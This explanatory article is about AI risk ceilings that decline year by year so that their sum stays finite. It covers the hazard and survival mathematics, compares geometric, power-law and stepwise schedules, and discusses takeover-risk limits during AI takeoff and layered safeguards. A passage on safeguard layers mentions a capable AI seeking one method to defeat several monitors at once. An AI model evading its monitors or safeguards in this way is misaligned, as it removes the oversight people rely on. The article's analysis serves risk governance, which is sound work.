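# Declining annual AI risk ceilings that add up to a finite total

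## Why a fixed yearly risk limit is not enough

An annual AI risk ceiling is a limit on the probability that artificial intelligence causes an irreversible catastrophe in a given year. Irreversible catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. A ceiling of 0.1 percent, for instance, would require AI developers to keep that probability below one in a thousand every year.

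Over long periods, whether a yearly risk ceiling declines matters more than the level at which it starts. A catastrophe of this kind only has to happen once, so under a constant ceiling the total risk permitted approaches certainty over time. If the ceiling falls fast enough, the ceilings of all future years add up to a finite total, and humanity keeps a real chance of never suffering the catastrophe. The mathematics is old and fairly simple. Game theorists applied it to nuclear war in the 1980s, and philosophers and economists later applied it to human extinction in general, but it has had little use in AI policy so far.

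### Hazard, survival and the ceiling

A probability of catastrophe means little without a stated period. For this reason, Hellman avoids the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on the risk that nuclear deterrence fails. The usual way to include a period is to use the hazard rate, or hazard, which is the chance per month or year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard in 2100 is the danger that people alive in 2100 would face. It differs from the chance, seen from today, that the catastrophe happens in 2100, because that chance also depends on avoiding catastrophe until then.

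Hazard can change sharply over time. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10 percent of the nuclear-war risk of a sixty-six-year period, though it made up only 0.13 percent of the time. Long-run risk depends on the cumulative hazard, H, which is the hazard added up over the whole period. Over a very short stretch of length dt with hazard h, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − h·dt. Multiplying these chances over all the stretches in the period gives the survival probability, e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

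*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, gives an example in which a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly lower than the cumulative hazard because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none has happened already. This gap is negligible at small values and widens as the cumulative hazard grows. A monthly hazard can even exceed 1. In Gan's main scenario it peaks at 1.20 a month, and a full month at that rate would bring about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

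A risk ceiling is the highest hazard that a rule allows in a given period. The actual hazard may be much lower, so calculations that start from a ceiling give the worst outcome the rule allows rather than a forecast.

### What a constant limit permits

Suppose a law caps the hazard at 0.1 percent a year and developers take on the full amount allowed. After a century, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 and the probability of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. After a thousand years, the probability is 63 percent. After ten thousand years, the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000. The table gives the same calculation for looser and stricter limits.

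| Constant hazard per year | Catastrophe within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 63 percent | 99.995 percent | practically certain |
| 0.1 percent | 9.5 percent | 63 percent | 99.995 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 1.0 percent | 9.5 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.001 percent | 0.1 percent | 1.0 percent | 9.5 percent |

Each row of the table repeats the row above it, shifted one column to the right, because a constant limit that is ten times stricter takes ten times as many years to reach the same total risk. The stricter limit does not change the eventual outcome. At 1 percent a year, the top row of the table, Hellman points out that a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war, assuming a lifetime of 85 years.

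One can object that nobody needs to survive for ever, and a constant yearly limit does work over a finite period if it is small enough. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an extreme example. If the last stars die in a trillion years, and humanity holds its yearly risk at 1 in 100 trillion until then, the total risk is about 1 percent.

A constant yearly limit has to be very small from the first year to keep the total risk low. To keep the total at 1 percent over ten thousand years, the limit must be one in a million a year. Over a million years, it must be one in 100 million, which by Hellman's comparison is about the yearly chance that an extinction-level asteroid hits the Earth. A regulator who cannot get AI risk that low at first has to start with a higher limit and lower it later to keep the total small. The practical case for a declining ceiling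 therefore holds even over a finite period, because it allows more risk in the early years, when safety is presumably hardest, than a constant ceiling with the same total.

### The finite-sum condition

Long-run survival has a positive probability if and only if the hazard falls fast enough that the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite.

In continuous time, the probability of surviving to a given time is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard up to that time. Since H never decreases, it either levels off at a finite value, which keeps the survival probability above zero, or grows without bound, which drives the survival probability toward zero.

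Regulators will more likely think in years. If pₙ is the probability of catastrophe in year n, given survival up to that year, then the chance of surviving N years is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). If no pₙ equals 1, this product stays above some positive number for all N exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

The chance of surviving a year with risk p is 1 − p, which is never larger than e^(−p). The chance of surviving N years is therefore at most e^(−(p₁ + … + p_N)). If the yearly risks add up to infinity, this upper bound goes to zero as N grows, and so does the chance of survival.

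Conversely, suppose the sum of the yearly probabilities is finite. Then after some year, the remaining probabilities add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so anyone who reaches that year has a better than even chance of surviving all the years after it. The chance of reaching that year is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. The chance of surviving every year is the product of these two chances, so it is positive too.

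By the same two inequalities, if the yearly probabilities of catastrophe add up to B, and B is below 1, the probability of surviving forever lies between 1 − B and e^(−B). For a total of 1 percent, it lies between 99 and 99.005 percent. So if the sum of all present and future ceilings, the total allowance, is small, it is very close to the largest probability of catastrophe that the rule permits over all time.

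A finite total is a weak requirement on its own, since a total of 5 is finite but leaves a survival probability of 0.7 percent. Whether the total is finite depends entirely on the distant future, because any finite run of bad years adds only a finite amount, but its size may depend mostly on the next few decades. A useful rule therefore needs to keep annual risk falling over the long run and also keep the total small.

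Long-run survival depends on the actual hazard, while a rule only sets ceilings on it. If the ceilings cover every source of the danger and have a finite sum, and everyone obeys them, then the actual hazard also has a finite sum and long-run survival has a positive probability. Ceilings with a finite sum are therefore sufficient for this, but not necessary. Suppose the ceiling is constant at 0.1 percent a year, but the actual hazard starts at 0.1 percent and halves every ten years because the technology gets safer by itself. The total risk for all time is then about 1.4 percent. The ceiling did not cause this decline, and it would also have allowed the hazard to stay at 0.1 percent forever, which would make catastrophe nearly certain. Long-run survival is possible under a constant ceiling, but it depends on whether something else makes the hazard fall.

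### From nuclear war to existential security

*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989), first circulated as a working paper in 1986, is an early analysis along these lines. It assumes a starting probability of nuclear war that falls by some factor each year. If that factor is constant, the probability that war ever comes stays below 1, whatever the starting probability, but with no reduction it goes to 1. The paper's numerical comparisons of starting probabilities and reduction factors showed that the reduction factor was especially important.

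They also covered a case that is easier to get wrong, in which the proportion by which the risk falls each year itself shrinks at a constant rate. The eventual probability of war is again 1. Suppose the yearly risk drops by 10 percent in the first year, then by 9 percent, then by 8.1 percent, with each reduction nine tenths the size of the one before. The risk falls every year but never gets below about 36 percent of its starting level, so the world ends up facing a nearly constant hazard. Safety work with diminishing returns could easily follow this path.

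In *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes at length, the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to all existential risks, those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord calls the goal existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, Ord calculates, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be 90.46 percent. The risks in this example add up to 10 percent, so by the inequalities above the chance must lie between 90 and 90.48 percent.

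Ord describes the sum as a "strict risk budget", a non-renewable resource for the generations to share. A declining ceiling is one way to write such a budget into rules. Ord argues that meeting it may not require each generation to try harder than the last, because some work, such as building an institution to manage existential risk or understanding the dangers better, also protects many later centuries. Constant effort might therefore produce a falling risk. Humanity might also run out of new dangerous technologies to invent. Ord offers these only as reasons to think a decline is possible. The post adds that the risk can rise occasionally as long as the trend is down.

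In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state the condition in its general form. They call the path of the hazard over time the hazard curve and the area under it cumulative risk. Survival is possible if and only if this area is finite. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so freezing technology forever, even at a level that looks safe, would hold the hazard above zero and make catastrophe certain in the long run. This claim covers only human-made risk. They leave out natural disasters, citing an estimate that natural existential hazard is below one in 870,000 a year.

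Another of their examples shows that a hazard can fall towards zero and still fall too slowly. In it, safety measures cut the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², where t is time, while advancing technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k, so the hazard is (1 + t)^(k − 2). With k = 0.5, the area under the hazard curve is finite. With k = 1.5, the hazard still declines every year and approaches zero, but the area is infinite and the survival probability goes to zero. Only the pace of technology differs between the two cases. This is uncomfortable for AI because its capabilities are growing quickly.

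### One percent per company per month

The best-known numerical ceiling for AI comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. It followed an open letter in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Under the group's four options, the government could pause improvements to the strongest models, set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, restrict which models companies may use to automate their own research, or limit the level of risk. The group considers a risk limit ideal if a government could run it well. Third-party assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay within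 a limit, "less than 1% existential risk per month" in the example.

The 1 percent comes from judgments about a period the group calls takeoff, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. The assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent at full speed and at around 40 percent under the risk limit, with the United States still ahead of China. A probability of 40 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Dividing this among the three leading companies over 18 months gives 0.95 percent per company per month, or roughly 1 percent.

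So the group worked backwards from what it thought achievable in a race. It calls the threshold enormously high in one sense, and compares it with the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. The total risk also depends on how long takeoff lasts, and a company that slows down to meet the limit takes longer than 18 months to get through it. If the three companies each used their full 1 percent a month for 30 months, the probability of takeover would be 59 percent. The group also expects the early months to carry less risk than the later ones, so it would set the monthly maximum above the average.

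A constant cap at this level makes sense only for a short period. Three companies each running a 1 percent risk a month add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.36 a year, which would bring the probability of catastrophe to 97 percent within ten years. Nobody is proposing to keep the cap that long. The AI Futures Project thinks pacing by the United States alone could gain at most a year or so before China catches up. It expects domestic rules to be useful for only a limited time and hopes an international agreement will follow. The threshold could change as evidence comes in, for example becoming tighter if China also regulates or looser if China accelerates. The group does not specify how the limit should change once takeoff is over.

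Gan used this example to ask what such a cap would guarantee. The model counts hazard only during takeoff, assuming the danger then ends, perhaps because a highly capable AI still under human control can help align its successors. Development may take at most 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 months of permitted delay. Gan's ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for all companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, somewhat looser than in the original example. Over 30 months, this ceiling allows a cumulative hazard of 1.476, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of up to 77.2 percent.

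That 77 percent is more than the 75 percent that the same scenario assigns to full speed with no rule. But the comparison slightly understates the ceiling's benefit. At full speed, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, when capabilities rise sharply, and a monthly ceiling cuts off this peak. The risk would reach 77 percent only if the companies stayed at the limit from the first month to the last. In Gan's simulations, a company that spends a year on safety research first and then puts all its spare computing power into more of it ends up with a risk of 8 percent or less, provided that safety research is productive enough to keep the company under the ceiling at all. As Gan puts it, "the ceiling caps the hazard rather than setting it". The low figure depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The rule by itself guarantees only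 that the risk stays at or below 77 percent. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would bound the probability directly, and a total allowance is such a budget, spread over all future years.

### Existing AI rules and frameworks

A search found no AI law, company framework or policy proposal that commits to a declining ceiling on the probability of catastrophe. The search did not go through every statute and company policy line by line, so there may be an exception.

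Most AI developers' rules do not limit probabilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, lists twelve companies with published safety policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers most often decide what risk to accept by using capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes several such thresholds, all of them qualitative. One framework has moderate, high and critical levels, based on how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. These lead respectively to release, no release and a halt to development. Qualitative levels like these cannot be added up over the years.

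Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever other companies have already released, it doesn't limit long-run risk, because it rises as they release more and a long series of small permitted increases can add up to any total.

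In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued for stating directly how much risk is too much, which they consider more principled than setting capability thresholds. An article with the same title on the OECD's AI policy site reports that participants in a discussion at the AI Action Summit saw difficulties in setting limits for AI as precise as those in aviation and nuclear power. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts, respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone and that there should be several types of threshold, but it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. A threshold needs a numerical value before the question of tightening it each year arises.

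## Geometric, power-law and stepwise schedules compared

Suppose a regulator has set a total risk allowance of 1 percent for all time and must divide it among the years. Three simple families of schedule cover most of the practical options. A geometric schedule lowers the ceiling by the same percentage every year. A power-law schedule divides the first-year ceiling by a power of the year number. A stepwise schedule holds the ceiling constant for several years and then drops it at a set date. Schedules with the same total can permit very different risks at a given time. A century after the start, the ceilings in the examples below differ by a factor of more than 300.

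### The total of each family

If a geometric schedule starts at a ceiling c and falls by a fraction d each year, the ceiling in year n is c(1 − d)^(n − 1). The ceilings add up to a total S = c/d, because multiplying each one by 1 − d gives the same list without its first entry, so S(1 − d) = S − c. Ceilings that start at 0.1 percent and fall 10 percent a year add up to 1 percent. If they fall only 1 percent a year, they add up to 10 percent. Halving the starting ceiling reduces the total as much as doubling the rate of decline.

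*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), a paper on how data, species or civilisations might last indefinitely, expresses such totals in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's hazard that would carry as much risk as the infinite future. For a geometric schedule in which the hazard falls by a fraction d each year, this number is 1/d. A hazard that falls 40 percent a year gives 2.5 years at risk, and one that falls 10 percent a year gives ten.

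In a power-law schedule, the ceiling in year n is c/n^p, so the total is c(1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + …), or c·ζ(p), where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The total is finite whenever p is above 1, because the bracketed terms after the first add up to less than the area under 1/x^p from 1 onwards, which is 1/(p − 1). As p approaches 1, ζ(p) grows without limit, and a larger share of the total falls in the distant future.

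| Power p | Years at risk, ζ(p) | First ceiling for a 1 percent total | Share of the total used in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.832 percent | 99.996 percent |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.608 percent | 99.4 percent |
| 1.5 | 2.61 | 0.383 percent | 92.4 percent |
| 1.1 | 10.58 | 0.094 percent | 40.4 percent |

A power-law schedule with an exponent of 1.1 takes about 580 years to use half of its total and 5.7 billion years to use nine tenths.

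A stepwise schedule holds the ceiling at c for a block of L years and then multiplies it by a step ratio r at the start of each new block. The first block adds Lc to the total, the second adds Lcr, the third adds Lcr², and so on. This is another geometric series, with total Lc/(1 − r).

### The hyperbolic schedule has no finite total

The power-law formula fails at p = 1, where the ceiling is c divided by the year number. Each ceiling in years 5 to 8 is at least c/8, so those four years add at least c/2. Years 9 to 16 also add at least c/2, as do years 17 to 32. Every doubling of the elapsed time adds at least c/2, so the total is infinite.

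The total grows extremely slowly, though. A ceiling of 0.1 percent divided by the year number adds up to 0.52 percent after a century and 0.75 percent after a thousand years. It passes 1 percent, the total for schedule A below over all time, in year 12,367. That is when the sum of 1/n first exceeds 10, according to OEIS's *A002387*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The total reaches 1.44 percent after a million years. It takes about 1.5 × 10^43 years to pass 10 percent, according to OEIS's *A082912*.

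A geometric schedule that also starts at 0.1 percent but falls by only 1 percent a year has a finite total of 10 percent, but its running total passes 1 percent in year 11. The hyperbolic schedule is better for anyone concerned with the next ten thousand years, even though its total is infinite.

An infinite total may also be tolerable if the schedule stops falling only at a very low level. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, uses a similar profile in a model where existential risk decays exponentially towards a long-run level. Suppose a ceiling starts at 0.1 percent, falls 10 percent a year and stops at one in a million, which it reaches in year 67. The total is infinite because the ceiling then stays constant, but a regulator might well accept this, since the constant part adds only 1 percent every 10,000 years.

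### Three schedules with a 1 percent total

Later sections use three example schedules, each with a total allowance of 1 percent.

- Schedule A is geometric. It starts at 0.1 percent and falls 10 percent a year.
- Schedule B is a power law, 0.608 percent divided by the square of the year number. The exact constant is 6/π² percent, because ζ(2) is π²/6.
- Schedule C is stepwise. It starts at 0.1 percent and halves every five years.

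| Year | Ceiling under A | Ceiling under B | Ceiling under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent | 0.608 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 10 | 0.0387 percent | 0.00608 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 25 | 0.00798 percent | 0.000973 percent | 0.00625 percent |
| 50 | 0.000573 percent | 0.000243 percent | 0.000195 percent |
| 100 | 0.00000295 percent | 0.0000608 percent | 0.00000019 percent |

The next table gives the share of the total that each schedule has used by the end of each year, and the cut it requires from that year to the next.

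| Year | Used, A | Used, B | Used, C | Next cut, A | Next cut, B | Next cut, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60.8% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 94.2% | 75% | 10% | 17.4% | 50% |
| 25 | 92.8% | 97.6% | 96.9% | 10% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 10% | 3.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.4% | 99.9999% | 10% | 2.0% | 50% |

Schedule B allows developers more risk than A in years 1 and 2, with a first-year ceiling six times as high. A's ceiling is higher from year 3 to year 62, usually by a wide margin, and B's is higher again from year 63 onwards. B suits a technology that is hard to make safe at first but improves very quickly afterwards. It also suits one whose safety improves ever more slowly in the long run, since from year 19 the annual cut B requires is smaller than A's 10 percent and keeps shrinking. Whether developers can achieve any of these cuts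 depends on the pace of safety research.

The people exposed to the risk have the opposite interests. If the hazard is always at the ceiling, someone born at the start of year 3 has 0.81 percent of risk ahead under A and 0.24 percent under B, counting all later years. Someone born at the start of year 63 has 0.0015 percent ahead under A and 0.0097 percent under B. For a person who lives through the first forty years, the two schedules are about equally dangerous, because 98.5 percent of each schedule's total risk falls in those years. But B puts three fifths of its risk into the first year, which would be hard to justify to anyone alive at the time.

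Much of B's steep start comes from counting the years from 1. If the count starts at 10 instead, a 1 percent total gives a first ceiling of 0.095 percent, close to A's. The first cut is then 17 percent instead of 75 percent. This shifted power law still has almost 9 percent of its total left after a century. A regulator can therefore combine a gentle start with a slow late decline, but the ceilings must be lower than A's for some years in between.

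Schedule C has the same starting ceiling and total as A, and it is easier to write into law because developers face only one large cut every five years. But holding the ceiling flat between cuts raises the total. Halving every five years is an average decline of 12.9 percent a year, and a smooth schedule falling at that rate from 0.1 percent would total 0.77 percent. The flat periods add the other 0.23 points. To keep the same total as A, C has to fall faster over the long run, and by year 100 its ceiling is a fifteenth of A's.

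### Steps that get longer

Regulators may want to leave more time between cuts as the cuts get harder. Whether the total stays finite then depends on how quickly the intervals lengthen compared with how far the ceiling drops at each step.

If each block is g times as long as the one before, it adds gr times as much to the total. The total is Lc/(1 − gr) when gr is below 1, and infinite otherwise. Suppose each block in schedule C is 1.5 times as long as the one before, so that the first three last 5, 7.5 and 11.25 years. If the ceiling still halves at each step, gr is 0.75 and the total doubles to 2 percent. If the blocks double in length instead, gr is 1, so every block adds 0.5 percent and the total is infinite.

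This last case is a stepwise version of a hyperbolic schedule, since the ceiling halves each time the elapsed time roughly doubles. Its total grows just as slowly, reaching 1 percent after 15 years, 2 percent after 75 years and 5 percent after 5,115 years. In general, a stepwise schedule with geometrically lengthening blocks behaves like a power law with p = ln(1/r)/ln(g), which is above 1 exactly when gr is below 1.

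Intervals that lengthen by a fixed number of years are much less of a problem. If the blocks last 5, 10, 15, 20 years and so on, and the ceiling halves at each step, the total is 2 percent. The total is finite for any fixed step ratio r below 1, because repeated multiplication by r eventually shrinks the ceiling faster than the blocks lengthen.

### Dividing an error allowance over endless tests

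The same arithmetic applies to repeated statistical tests. Any test of whether a drug works has some chance of a false positive, so a researcher who keeps testing new drugs will eventually approve one that does nothing. A standard remedy is alpha spending. The researcher sets a total allowance α and limits each test's false-positive probability to a fraction of it, with the fractions adding up to 1. As with a total allowance for catastrophe, the probability of even one false positive in the whole series then cannot exceed α, even if the series never ends.

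If researchers know in advance that they will run 100 tests, they can give each one a hundredth of the allowance, which is like a constant risk ceiling with an end date. But they often don't know how many tests they will run. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, give the example of a project to study 20,000 strains of genetically altered mice, where the set of hypotheses keeps growing as data come in. In this setting, called online testing, the shares have to shrink.

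In their experiments, Tian and Ramdas gave test k a share of 6/(π²k²), the same share that year k gets under schedule B. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026) deals with medical trials that new treatments can join at any time, and gives a power law with p = 1.6 as one option. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an AI system that modifies itself. Its rule lets the system adopt a change only if a statistical test shows an improvement, and limits the probability of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement. One of its sequences gives test k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), which leaves 1/(k + 1) of the allowance after k tests. The paper allows a hyperbolic sequence only when the number of tests has a declared maximum.

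| Share for test k | Test 1 | Test 100 | Left after 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, 100 tests | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Proportional to 1/k, 100 tests | 19.3% | 0.19% | 0% |
| 6/(π²k²) | 60.8% | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | 50% | 0.010% | 1.0% |
| Proportional to 1/k^1.6 | 43.7% | 0.028% | 4.6% |
| Proportional to 1/((k + 1) ln²(k + 1)) | 49.3% | 0.022% | 10.3% |

The last row belongs to a family that Tian and Ramdas recommend for very long series. It falls only slightly faster than the hyperbolic sequence, but its squared logarithm makes the total finite. They proved, for a standard testing problem, that the slower a power-law sequence falls, the more real effects an endless series of tests can be expected to find. If the series stops after a known number of tests, the best exponent is higher, and approaches 1 as that number grows. A regulator who expects the need for a ceiling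 to end within decades could use a steeper schedule for the same reason. The analogy is loose, because Tian and Ramdas treat every discovery as equally valuable, whereas an allowance for AI risk may be worth far more in one decade than another.

Sequences of this kind can also keep the total finite when the intervals double. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive error bounds that stay valid however long data collection continues. They divide time into periods that lengthen geometrically and give each period a share of the error allowance, with shares that fall geometrically or as a power law. A regulator could do the same with blocks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 years, giving them 0.608, 0.152, 0.068 and 0.038 percent of risk in turn. The yearly ceilings would then be 0.122, 0.0152, 0.0034 and 0.00095 percent, and the total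 would remain 1 percent even as the intervals keep doubling. This requires the yearly ceiling to fall by more than half at each step.

A finite allowance has a drawback in statistics too. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* describes it as wealth that only shrinks, until the tests are so strict that almost nothing passes, which researchers call alpha-death. In a simulated task, Wu and colleagues found that a test with a fixed sample limit detected a small but real improvement 28.7 percent of the time at the ordinary 5 percent error level, and 4.6 percent of the time at the level their rule assigns to the tenth test. Over 40 rounds of simulated self-modification, the rule reduced the share of runs with any false approval from between 3 and 4 percent to about 0.2 percent. It also approved fewer useful changes and required more testing. Nearly all the false approvals it prevented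 were of changes with no effect, so it avoided little harm.

More evidence can offset stricter tests. By a formula in the same paper, the required sample grows with the logarithm of 1 over the error level. For an 80 percent chance of approving a given improvement, the thousandth test would need about 3.2 times as many observations as an ordinary test at the 5 percent level. But Wu and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, only finitely many changes will ever pass if the evidence available for each test has a fixed limit.

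Some statistical methods avoid alpha-death by letting the allowance recover. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) limit the expected number of bad software updates within a moving window, so the approval process regains its allowance as old tests drop out of the window. They consider an infinite window too strict in most cases. A moving window is reasonable for medical software, where a later update can correct a bad one. For an irreversible catastrophe, however, it would amount to a constant ceiling, and the total risk would again approach certainty.

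### Growing numbers of independent safeguards

A power-law schedule may require surprisingly few additional safeguards. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider an entity that keeps copies of itself in different places. In any period, each copy is lost independently with probability μ, and the surviving copies quickly replace the lost ones. With N copies, the chance of losing all of them in the same period is μ^N. If N stays fixed, this hazard is constant and the entity eventually loses every copy.

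They showed that a number of copies growing with the logarithm of time can be enough for a positive chance of surviving forever. If N is the logarithm of t to base a, then the hazard μ^N equals t^(−p), where p = ln(1/μ)/ln(a). The hazard therefore falls as a power law, and the total is finite when p is above 1, which means that a must be below 1/μ. If μ is 10 percent, adding one copy for every tenfold increase in time is too slow, because the hazard is proportional to 1/t and the total is infinite. Adding two copies instead gives 1/t², the shape of schedule B. Eubanks worked out the case of adding one copy every year. The hazard then falls geometrically, and even if each copy has only an even chance of lasting a year, the chance of lasting forever is 29 percent.

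In AI development, the copies could be layers of protection, such as training against harmful behaviour, monitoring of the system's actions, limits on its access to networks and human review of important decisions. Suppose each layer has an independent 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, and a catastrophe happens only if every layer fails in the same year. Each additional layer then divides the hazard by ten. The table shows how many layers would keep the hazard within each schedule.

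| Year | Layers under A | Layers under B | Layers under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 9 | 63 |

Schedule B requires two more layers for every tenfold increase in time, while A requires another layer about every 22 years forever, and C about every 17 years. Over a millennium, this is the largest practical difference between the families, and it favours a power law if adding layers is the main way to reduce the hazard.

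Independence can also make the total risk finite when each hazard alone falls too slowly. Sandberg and Armstrong note that if the risk to a single copy falls as 1/t, its total is infinite, but one additional copy is enough to give a chance of indefinite survival. The chance of losing both in the same period falls as 1/t², which has a finite total. The same would be true of two independent safeguards whose failure rates each fall as 1/t.

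All of this depends on the failures being independent, which Sandberg and Armstrong call "in practice a very hard problem". According to an article in Communications of the ACM, it is surprisingly difficult to say how many copies are enough even for ordinary data storage. AI safeguards can fail together for additional reasons. Two monitors built from the same model could miss the same kind of attack, and a capable system trying to get past its safeguards could look for one method that defeats several of them. Sandberg and Armstrong's model assumes random losses. It also assumes that someone notices and repairs a failed copy before the others fail, so they suggest having several independent systems to maintain the copies too.

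If layer failures are partly correlated, more layers are needed, but the number still grows with the logarithm of time. For example, if half the layers always fail together, that half counts as one layer, so it takes twelve layers to match seven independent ones. But any constant chance that all the layers fail at once sets a minimum hazard, however many layers there are. Suppose one flaw in how a company trains its models has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of defeating every safeguard. The hazard would then exceed schedule B's ceiling from year 25, C's from year 36 and A's from year 45, and adding layers with the same flaw would not help.

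## Tying the ceiling to years, compute or capability

The schedules above lower the ceiling as years pass. A regulator could instead lower it each time developers double the computing power they use for training, or each time AI systems reach a new level of ability. This choice can decide whether the total allowance is finite. Suppose the ceiling starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves whenever AI reaches a set capability milestone. If a milestone comes every five years, this is schedule C, with a total of 1 percent. The total is 0.2 percent if milestones come every year and 4 percent if they come every twenty years. If progress ends after the third milestone, the ceiling stays at 0.0125 percent a year, and the total grows by 1 percent every 80 years without limit.

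### State risk and step risk

Whether to tie the ceiling to years, compute or capability depends on how the risk arises. State risk builds up with time spent at a capability level, because the longer companies run a model that might act against them, the more chances it has to do so. Step risk comes with each advance to a higher level, for example when a company trains a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

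Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a change of variable to work out how the speed of progress affects each kind of risk. Cumulative hazard is normally a sum over time. But if the technology level A always rises, the world passes through every level exactly once, and the time it spends on a short stretch of levels dA is dA divided by the speed of progress, Ȧ. The sum over time therefore equals a sum over technology levels:

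∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard at level A. Because speed is in the denominator, crossing a range of levels twice as fast halves the state risk from that range. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

For step risk, they let the hazard also depend on speed, in proportion to Ȧ^ζ. After the change of variable, each level contributes risk in proportion to Ȧ^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed cancels out, and an advance carries the same risk whether it takes a month or a decade. If ζ is 2, perhaps because simultaneous experiments make each other more dangerous, doubling the speed doubles the risk of each advance. Two models by the economist Charles Jones, one of them about AI, implicitly set ζ to 1. Gan's model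 likewise does this for step risk, but it also includes state risk. A slower path through the same capabilities therefore raises state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, apart from the effect of any safety research done in the extra time.

Yearly ceilings suit state risk. Those with a finite total limit the total risk at any pace of progress, even if progress stops, because the ceiling keeps falling every year. When applied to step risk, they also limit how much progress can occur. If every milestone carries a step risk of 0.1 percent, schedule A allows at most ten milestones ever. Allowing more would require later milestones to be safer.

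A separate ceiling on each advance suits step risk better. If the first advance may carry a risk of 0.1 percent and the limit falls by 10 percent with each later one, all advances together carry at most 1 percent, however long they take. But this rule doesn't limit the risk between advances. If progress stops at a level with a state hazard of 0.05 percent a year, developers never break the rule, but the probability of catastrophe reaches 39 percent after a thousand years and then approaches certainty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in the 2025 version of their paper that the rate of technology growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero, partly because new technology can protect against existing dangers.

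### Calendar years

A ceiling tied to calendar years requires no measurement beyond the hazard estimate, because nobody can dispute the date. Developers know far in advance which limit they will face, and the only way to game the schedule is to persuade the government to change it. Faster AI progress doesn't raise the risk permitted in a given year, so developers have to add protection faster or slow down. The ceiling keeps falling even if progress stops, so companies have to keep making their existing systems safer.

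If the ceiling is tied to calendar years, a year may be too long between checks. In Gan's scenario, capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, because AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. Developers cross the upper half of the capability range in the last 3 months of an 18-month takeoff. Suppose an assessor checks them once a year. Solving Gan's equations for month 12 gives a capability of 29 percent of the range and a hazard of 0.035 a month, which is below the scenario's ceiling of 0.049, so the assessor approves. About five weeks later the hazard passes the ceiling, and by month 18 it is 34 times as high as at the check. Almost nine tenths of the takeoff's cumulative hazard comes after the check, and the next check is due in month 24, six months after the takeoff ends.

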